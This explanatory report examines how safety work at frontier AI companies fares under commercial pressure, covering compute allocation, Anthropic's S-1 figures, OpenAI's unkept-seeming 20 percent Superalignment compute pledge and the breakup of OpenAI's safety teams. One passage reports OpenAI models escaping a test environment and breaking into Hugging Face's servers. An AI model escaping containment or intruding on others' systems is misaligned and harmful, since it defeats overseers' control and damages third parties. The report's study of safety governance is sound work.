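# How AI safety work fares under commercial pressure at AI companies

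## What is safety work at an AI company, and why are its returns hard to see?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sell access to them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies also employ people to do safety work, which is the research, testing, monitoring and engineering meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Safety work includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Capability research, by contrast, makes models more powerful.

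An organisation's preventive capacity is the people, tools, money and authority it keeps to stop problems before they occur. Some AI companies house theirs in a safety group, a team with its own head and budget that is separate from the teams that build products. Others rely on embedded staff, safety specialists who work inside the research or product teams and report to the managers there. The largest companies have also published safety frameworks, which specify the tests, safeguards or pauses that particular model capabilities trigger.

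Safety staff need compute (the processing power of AI chips) that could otherwise be used for other work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means running it many thousands of times, and studying how a training method goes wrong usually means training models with it.

### One pool of chips

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a frontier company's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Serving customers means running finished models to do paid work, such as answering questions and writing code. Chip time used for safety research can't also be used to earn revenue or advance the next model.

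Anthropic confirmed much of this in its S-1, the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public. In passages that Gan quotes, the company described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. It plans that pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and demand for compute has historically exceeded what the company has.

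Compute is fungible, or interchangeable: the chips used for safety work could also be used to make the product, unlike a factory's sprinkler system. The total is also hard to change quickly, since Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts signed well before the chips go into use. So within any one quarter, more compute for safety means less for something else, and the people who lose it can usually point to a specific loss, such as a delayed training run or customers who hit a usage limit.

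A compute pool planned as a total also has no separate allocation for safety. Safety compute can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it if other jobs keep going to the front of the queue. It is also hard to measure afterwards. Gan points out that Anthropic's own estimate, about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026, relies on best-effort labels.

Because chips are interchangeable, a company that wanted to multiply its safety research could reassign chips without building anything. But whoever sets priorities that month decides how many chips safety research gets. Lasting protection requires a commitment structure, an arrangement that makes it difficult or damaging for the company to withdraw support from preventive work later. OpenAI attempted one in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to safety research.

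A company's safety share is the fraction of its compute that goes to safety work. It means little without the total it is a fraction of, since 6 percent of research compute is less than 6 percent of all compute. Totals also change quickly. By Gan's reading of the accounts, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion, four times as much, in the same quarter of 2026. If a safety team's share had dropped from 8 percent to 2 percent over that year, its spending would have stayed the same, and someone could truthfully report either a collapse or a steady budget.

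Safety researchers probably compete for chips more with the development of the next model than with paying customers. Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. At OpenAI, research and development took about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and has been turning away customers it could have sold to. Gan infers from these forgone sales that the company values an hour of research compute more than the revenue that hour would earn. Developing the next model is still commercial work, because the company will be selling that model next year.

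### When the return shows

Capability research also takes time to produce a return, but that return arrives on a known date and everyone can see it. The company releases a new model, it scores higher than the old one, and customers decide whether to buy it. Safety work varies much more in when its returns arrive and how easy they are to see.

Some safety work has immediate benefits that users notice. Making a model more reliable, so that it invents fewer facts or deletes fewer files by mistake, also improves the product. Misuse filters, which block requests for help with things like hacking or weapons, are nearly as visible. A manager can count blocked requests, and a corporate buyer may ask about the filters before signing a contract.

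Tests for dangerous capabilities help a company decide whether a model is ready for release. Before a launch, testers check whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the company's safety framework ties the results to a safeguard or a delay. Few people see the benefit of this work, and it tends to look like a setback. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors it has held back some releases and restricted early access to models to give its safety measures time to catch up. Outsiders can see a delay but not what would have happened without it, and when a test finds nothing, people can easily conclude afterward that it was unnecessary.

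Alignment research for models stronger than today's has no such date, and neither does much of interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. Any benefits from this research will come in systems that do not exist yet and from accidents that never happen. Such benefits are invisible returns, because nobody can directly observe harm that did not occur.

Unfortunately, this may also be the work that most needs doing early. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts, with a 75 percent chance of humans losing control if the company carries on as usual. (The 75 percent is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate.) Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8 percent of all compute, taken from customers' share, lowers the risk to 57.7 percent. If customers give up the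 same amount in total, but safety work starts with more than a third of all compute and its share then tapers off, the risk falls to 51.0 percent. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained reduces every later risk, and three quarters of the danger in the scenario comes in the second half of capability development. The exact numbers deserve little weight, but the case for acting early depends only on risk growing with capability and safety knowledge lasting. If both are true, the best time to devote compute to safety is while the models still look fairly harmless.

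These kinds of work overlap in practice. A technique that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more closely will often make it a better assistant too. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced a charitable fund eight days before the company's prospectus became public, grouped safety and interpretability research with activities that have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and gave that combination as the reason for keeping them inside the company. This is somewhat reassuring, since profitable work needs less protection. But it justifies safety research only to the extent that the research has for-profit value, and Anthropic did not separate the research that has plenty from the research that has almost none.

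### Two percent a year

A good safety record is weak evidence that a prevention programme works. Suppose a company faces a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year, and a programme would cut that to 0.5 percent, preventing three out of every four disasters. A manager who holds the job for three years would have a 94 percent chance (0.98³) of seeing no disaster without the programme, and a 98.5 percent chance (0.995³) with it.

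So the manager will almost certainly have a clean record whether or not the programme works. A board member might start out thinking the programme is equally likely to work as described or to do nothing. After three quiet years, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) would raise the probability that it works from 50 percent to 51 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 194 quiet years. Pooling the records of ten such companies, each with three quiet years, would raise the probability to only 61 percent.

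A disaster would be far more informative. If the programme does nothing, a disaster is about four times as likely over the three years, so a single one should cut the board member's confidence in the programme from 50 percent to 20. Anyone judging prevention by outcomes alone therefore learns most of what they can only when the disaster it was meant to prevent happens.

A manager can have an incentive to scrap the programme even when it is worth its cost. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the programme saves an average of $1.5 billion a year and costs $400 million. Scrapping it would still show a certain saving of $1.2 billion in the accounts over three years. The manager would have a 94 percent chance of not having to explain the decision in that time, and if the disaster came in year five, a successor would have to deal with it.

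Real AI companies are in a worse position than this. Their managers don't have the 2 percent or the 0.5 percent, and the underlying risk changes while they collect data because the models keep changing. They can look at substitutes such as near misses, test results and experts' estimates of how far a piece of work has lowered a risk. These are much better than waiting for a disaster, but someone has to judge how each one relates to the disaster, and people with a launch date to meet may judge that differently from others.

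Safety teams also have trouble showing their value, because a useless programme would produce the same, or nearly the same, clean record as a good one. A manager can fairly ask what the money is buying, since the fact that returns are hard to see doesn't show that they exist.

### Commercial pressure in late 2026

The most detailed recent figures are for Anthropic, because its share offering forced it to publish its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, up 1,127 percent from a year earlier (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). But its growth had slowed, and it had returned to operating losses (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The immediate cause of the loss was spending on chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an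 operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, and puts the company's commitments to buy compute at $895.4 billion.

Those commitments are probably the heaviest pressure on the company. Anthropic owes much of the money even if customers use its models very little, while many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Management aims to keep increasing the revenue it earns per dollar of compute, which was a little over two dollars in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Alignment research for future models can only lower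 that ratio in the quarter when it happens. Capability research lowers it too, but the company has a product to show for it afterwards.

Rivals' releases quickly add to this commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter partly to users disliking three of its models (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5) while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development, and it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one close reader's interpretation of a document written to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required a real sacrifice.

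Anthropic's offering was the largest stock-market debut on record and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). One day before pricing, the company still planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began the next day. By the close on November 20, the underwriters had exercised their option to buy more shares, and Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

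Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the offering, so a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for any neglect of safety work. Compute is scarce, and so is the attention of the people who allocate it. New shareholders also can't simply dictate what the company does. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must by law balance their financial interests against its stated public purpose, and Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote through a special share.

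### What would count as evidence of harm

None of these figures shows that pressure has damaged safety work. A company under great pressure can still protect its preventive capacity. It can also let that capacity decay for other reasons, such as because the research wasn't producing results or because leaders honestly came to think the risk was smaller.

Good evidence would link a loss of safety capacity to a commercial cause. For example, safety's share of a stated total could fall when competition intensifies and hold steady otherwise. Documents or several people who were there could confirm that managers cut short a planned test to meet a launch date. It would also count if a company kept a promise while doing so had little effect on its business and dropped it once it did, particularly if the company had no new safety argument for dropping it. Accounts from staff who quit are valuable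 because few others know what happened, but people who leave angry are not a random sample of those who did the work.

A reorganisation alone is weak evidence of how safety work is faring. Suppose a company dissolves a separate safety team of forty and moves everyone into the group that trains its models. They may gain influence because they now work where decisions are made, or they may spend the next year fixing whatever the launch schedule requires because their new managers are responsible for the launch. The announcement would read the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an observer would need to know how many of the forty still do safety work a year later, how much compute they get, and whether any of them can delay a release. A team can also keep its name and leader while its members lose their safety work, their compute and their power to delay a release, all without a public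 announcement.

A company's total safety budget can also mislead. If safety work gets cut because its returns are hard to see, companies under pressure should first cut alignment and interpretability research for future models, while maintaining or expanding work on filters and reliability. A company could then report a rising safety budget in the same year that it dropped most of its long-term research. If companies cut work on filters just as heavily, that would suggest some other cause.

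## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The returns on this kind of safety work are the hardest to see, and OpenAI tried to protect it by pledging, in *Introducing Superalignment*, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to "superintelligence alignment".

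OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so it promised nothing out of the compute it would acquire afterwards. The South China Morning Post, however, described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the total sound as if it would grow with the company. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

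OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". But at the top of the announcement, it said it was starting a team and dedicating the compute "to this effort". A reader in 2023 could fairly conclude that most of the compute was for Superalignment, though OpenAI never quite wrote that.

OpenAI's research plan was first to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. This suggests that OpenAI would need the most compute towards the end of the plan.

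### Refused requests for chips

By mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike had left OpenAI and the company had disbanded the Superalignment team. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

According to these people, Superalignment got its chips through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra compute, which staff called "flex" compute. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

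This process does not seem to have reserved any chips for the pledge. OpenAI had made a four-year promise, but the team still had to argue for its compute every three months, like every other team.

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. This ambiguity would weaken a team leader's case for appealing a refusal, because the leader couldn't say how much compute the team was due that quarter.

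Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and any from the disbanded team had reason to be bitter. They also had good reason to hide their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the terms. The sources' account looks solid on the central point. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. When it replied to US senators two months later, it disputed who the compute was for but did not claim that the team had received a fifth.

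The cause of the shortage is less clear. Five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. A sixth said the shortage began in the team's first days. So internal politics explains some of the decline, but perhaps not the original shortage.

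Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He saw the decisions up close, but Kahn did not trace which projects got the chips that Superalignment had asked for. They could have gone to a product launch or to research on the next model.

OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about the research. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, described an approach to safety that relied much more on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. If they already thought this in 2023, they had a scientific reason to refuse the team's requests. That reason would not excuse them from the pledge, because OpenAI had made it to support research on future systems.

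A more generous defence is that a team of about 25 people could not have made good use of a fifth of OpenAI's compute in its first year. This is plausible, especially since the plan called for heavy use of compute later. But the team was asking for more compute than it got while its share was still far below 20 percent. It published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

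### The New Yorker's figure and the Musk trial

A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that Superalignment had received only 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to a second-hand summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary does not specify the total or the months that the figure covers. The figure fits Kahn's reporting, but it may partly rest on the same sources, so it should not count as fully independent confirmation.

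Sworn testimony in a 2026 trial settled less than it could have. A jury in Oakland, California, heard a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, AGI Readiness. She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed a lot of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever told the court that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

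Both witnesses described how OpenAI's priorities had changed, which doesn't show how many chips a team received. The Mendocino Voice did not report anyone asking Campbell about the 20 percent. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the case was about whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show whether it kept its compute pledge.

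### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually using. Their description of the commitment also left out the words "secured to date".

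Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the senators on July 31 that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV (2024) reported. He said OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" over "a multi-year period", and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman answered publicly on August 1, posting that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

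OpenAI is right that it never promised the compute to a single team. In 2023 it wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's finding about Superalignment therefore can't prove by itself that OpenAI broke its promise, since other teams might have been using compute for the same purpose.

The purpose of the pledge had also changed, from superintelligence alignment in 2023 to AI safety in general in 2024, which could include misuse filters for ChatGPT or tests before a launch. In 2023, OpenAI had said that it was already doing such work and that the new team's work would be in addition to it. If existing safety work counted towards the 20 percent, the company could have met part of the pledge, perhaps most of it, without giving any team more chips. OpenAI had said only that the team's work would be additional, not that the compute would be. Even so, it is hard to read "superintelligence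 alignment" as including misuse filters.

Altman's post, by contrast, appeared to enlarge the pledge. It left out "secured to date", so he seemed to be promising a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including the chips it had bought since 2023, which would have been far more expensive. The wording was probably just loose, because Kwon had kept the past tense a day earlier and neither man announced a new promise.

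Neither of them answered the senators' question about steps with anything measurable, such as how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far. The claim to be upholding the pledge was also nearly impossible to disprove. The pledge covered "the next four years", which end in July 2027, and set no interim targets, so OpenAI can say until the last day that it intends to deliver.

### What the pledge was worth

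The faster OpenAI's total compute grows, the smaller the share a fixed amount represents. Suppose the total triples every year and OpenAI keeps using a fifth of its July 2023 stock for alignment. After *t* years, that fifth is 20 ÷ 3ᵗ percent of the total. The table compares this with using 5 percent of the 2023 stock each year and with using a constant fifth of all compute. Each entry is a percentage of OpenAI's total compute at the time.

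| | 20% of the 2023 stock, used continuously | 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| July 2024 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 20 |
| July 2025 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 20 |
| July 2026 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 20 |
| July 2027 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 20 |
| All four years together | 1.1 | 0.27 | 20 |

Over the four years, a constant fifth of all OpenAI's compute would come to about 18 times as much as a fifth of the 2023 stock, and about 73 times as much as the 5-percent version. The promise is therefore much larger if it means "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" than if it is read strictly as covering only compute "secured to date."

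Tripling is an assumption based on spending data collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its researcher Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Brockman also testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

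Compute can grow faster than spending, however, because newer chips do more work per dollar. They also do more work per watt, so compute can grow faster than electrical power too. Epoch AI also tracks the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Some outside forecasts for 2026 have power at OpenAI and Anthropic growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3, from which Epoch AI infers that their compute will grow by a factor of about 4. Assuming that OpenAI's compute tripled each year is therefore more likely to overstate the pledge's value than to understate it. A fifth of the 2023 stock would be 0.08 percent of the total by July 2027 if compute had quadrupled every year since 2023, and 1.25 percent if it had only doubled.

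The calculation also assumes that the 2023 chips stay in use for four years. This is reasonable because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts and keeps the chips for several years. If OpenAI retired some of them early, it could still deliver the same amount of computation on newer chips.

Based on Brockman's figure, and assuming every unit of compute costs the same, a fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2026 would cost roughly $10 billion, and a fifth of the 2023 stock about $350 million.

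The pledge was therefore hardest to keep at the beginning. In July 2023, setting aside a fifth of the stock would have meant taking chips from almost everyone else at the company. A year later the same amount was a fifteenth of the total, and by December 2026 about half a percent. Keeping the promise would have required a large sacrifice only in the first year, when Kahn's sources saw their requests refused. If OpenAI now delivered the full amount before the deadline, that would be weak evidence of how it acts when safety requires such a sacrifice.

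Using a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute for four years is equivalent to using all of it for 0.8 years. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, it would be 81 times as large in July 2027 and could do the same amount of computation in about three and a half days. If the promise meant only 5 percent of the 2023 compute in each of the four years, this would take less than one day.

The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is also ambiguous. If it refers to OpenAI's total compute at the time, the size of any shortfall depends on how the pledge is read. If the whole pledge was for Superalignment, the team would have been entitled to a fifth of the 2023 stock, which was 20 percent of the total at first and about 8 percent by May 2024, as the total grew. It would then never have received more than about a quarter of its due. Under the 5-percent reading, its entitlement would have fallen from 5 percent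 to 2 percent, and a team that was getting 2 percent would have roughly matched it in its last month. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, the team wasn't owed more than it got.

The last reading is the most favorable to OpenAI, and it fits the plan to automate alignment research first and scale it up later. But the plan called for vast amounts of compute at the end, and a fixed share of the 2023 stock is no longer a vast amount by then. OpenAI could fulfill such a promise in half a week in 2027, so it would have been of little use to the project it was supposed to support. Waiting also gives up the advantage of an early start, as Gan's model illustrates.

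No one has proven that OpenAI literally broke its pledge, but there is fairly good evidence that it did not give the Superalignment team what most people thought the team had been promised.

### The missing terms

For anyone to check the promise, OpenAI would have needed to settle at least six things in advance.

- The total. "Secured" could cover only the chips that OpenAI was already using, or also those it had under contract for later delivery. OpenAI published neither amount, so outsiders knew the percentage but not what it was a percentage of.
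- The period. Four years set an end date. It did not tell anyone how much compute was due in the first quarter, or whether the company could leave nearly all of it to the last.
- The recipients. OpenAI named one team as its main bet and expected others to help, without dividing the compute between them.
- What counts as safety. OpenAI's own example of an existing alignment technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The same technique makes ChatGPT a better product. Counting those training runs could change the safety share a lot without changing any research.
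- Who checks. OpenAI named no auditor and promised no regular report, so the public relied on what employees were willing to disclose.
- What follows a breach. The company attached no penalty to missing the target and gave the team no right to claim chips it was owed.

A public schedule of how much compute the team would get each quarter would probably have helped it most. Leike could then have pointed to a specific shortfall, and McGrew would have had to explain why OpenAI was missing its target. Because there was no schedule, the leaders who supported the pledge could refuse individual requests without deciding to break it.

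It was hard for outsiders to find out whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because nobody had the job of checking. Only employees knew how many chips the team was getting, and those who left risked losing their equity if they criticised the company in public.

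## What became of OpenAI's safety teams?

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after ten months and later closed two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In July 2026 it put its safety staff under a vice-president who also oversees research. By the end of that month it had divided up the work of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, though it denies disbanding the team.

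| Team | Task | Lifespan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI folded its work into other research |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Until October 2024 | OpenAI disbanded it |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | September 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |
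| Preparedness | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | 2023 to July 2026, or to the present if OpenAI is right | Senior staff responsible for separate subjects now do its work |

### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024. Sutskever expected the company to build AGI that would be "both safe and beneficial". But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He told his remaining colleagues that he was counting on them to "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

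Leike's statement is the better evidence because, under OpenAI's exit agreements, he could have lost his equity for criticizing the company but not for praising it. But he also had a grievance, since OpenAI had refused his team much of the compute it wanted.

OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people that same week and merged its work into broader research. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by emphasizing their tests of models under development. That month, OpenAI also created a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects. Such a committee can't replace the team's research, though it can review launches.

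Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that some of those people had moved to other teams in the company where they could work on similar projects. But he also told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had been working on AGI safety were left by August. He attributed this to people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published.

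Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before most of the others, so he was counting from outside, but his number of departures is probably about right, since Goldman named ten people who had gone, including Sutskever and Leike. His count followed one group of people over time, so it apparently left out anyone OpenAI hired for this work during the year. It also left out the staff who worked on the safety of existing models. OpenAI therefore lost close to half of its experienced AGI safety researchers within months, which is serious, but its total safety effort could have shrunk, held steady or even grown. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took pride in its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems", which doesn't show how the total changed.

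### Was Mission Alignment a safety team?

AGI Readiness closed in October 2024, five months after Superalignment. It was the team of Rosie Campbell, who testified in the Musk trial.

A few weeks before that team closed, OpenAI had started another, called Mission Alignment. On September 25, 2024, the day Murati announced she was leaving, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead it. The new team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In early 2026, OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Achiam left the company in July, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

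Most of the team's work was probably not safety work, because promoting a mission is not research, testing, monitoring or engineering. The work may have helped safety indirectly, since employees who take the mission seriously could be quicker to object to a rushed launch. Still, the team's closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats the people who test its models.

Journalists disagree about whether to count Mission Alignment among the safety structures OpenAI has taken apart. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) lists three and leaves it out. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* includes it and describes it as a predecessor of Preparedness, which can't be right because Preparedness is about a year older. Leaving Mission Alignment out gives a shorter and fairer list.

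### Safety and research under one vice-president

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Heidecke had taken over from Lilian Weng in 2024, so three people had held the job in about two years.

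Stan noted that this was also the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had merged its safety organisation into a group under a research lead. Either OpenAI had separated safety from research in between, or the first merger was incomplete. In both cases, safety staff had to adjust to a new chain of command twice.

The merger matters most when safety staff and researchers disagree, for example over whether a worrying test result should hold back a model. A vice-president in charge of both groups can settle the disagreement quickly and probably knows the model well enough to judge. But the same person has to explain any delay, and can overrule the safety staff before anyone more senior hears about the disagreement. This is less of a problem if staff can take a concern elsewhere, such as to the safety and security committee, without damaging their careers.

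### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. The Next Web reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run the team. After leading it for about five months, he moved to a narrower job studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

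OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18, adding that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also said the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts describe senior people dividing the work by subject, and neither describes OpenAI as abandoning it. They differ on whether what remains is still a team. OpenAI's statement named the person above the subject leaders, but nobody who runs Preparedness itself. If nobody replaced Scandinaro, "disbanded" fairly describes what happened to the team as a separate unit, even if its name survives.

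OpenAI's answer corrects the impression that nobody is in charge, since Jain is responsible for all three subjects. This may be less of a change than it seems, because Heidecke's work as head of safety systems already included the company's preparedness evaluations. But the available evidence suggests that OpenAI no longer has a leader who works only on catastrophic risk, as Jain also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

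A single owner is most useful for risks that span several subjects. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the problem involved hacking, misaligned goals and poor monitoring. A specialist in any one of these could reasonably assume that another specialist was dealing with it. A single owner is also easier to hold to account, because regulators and staff know who made the decision.

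There is also a good argument for spreading the work out. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers see problems sooner. Greg Brockman gave a similar reason, saying that OpenAI's technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. Other industries have more experience with the question of whether embedded staff keep enough independence to stop a launch.

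OpenAI also called the change streamlining. A commercial motive is plausible because the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. But neither The Next Web nor CTech cites a document or a witness connecting that instruction to Preparedness. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball", but that describes the mood at the company and doesn't explain the decision.

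### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson quit OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on the safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to 爱范儿.

Robinson argued in an Atlantic essay on October 3 that the problem was the culture. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (quoted in The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He said his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it was failing to take enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead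 David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing along with the models' capabilities, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Learning from mistakes is a sensible way to improve a product when each mistake does little harm and can be fixed, as when a chatbot gives some bad answers, but it works much less well if a single mistake could be a disaster, because the company may not get to apply the lesson.

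He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's error from causing an accident. Models would then take longer and cost more to develop, and the benefits would mostly be invisible.

Leike and Robinson made different complaints. Leike said in 2024 that safety was losing out to products, and his team's trouble getting compute is a fairly specific example. Robinson's complaint, more than two years later, was about how everyone at the company works, including people who care about safety. If he is right, giving safety teams more staff and chips would only partly help, because the launch schedule would still limit how carefully everyone could work.

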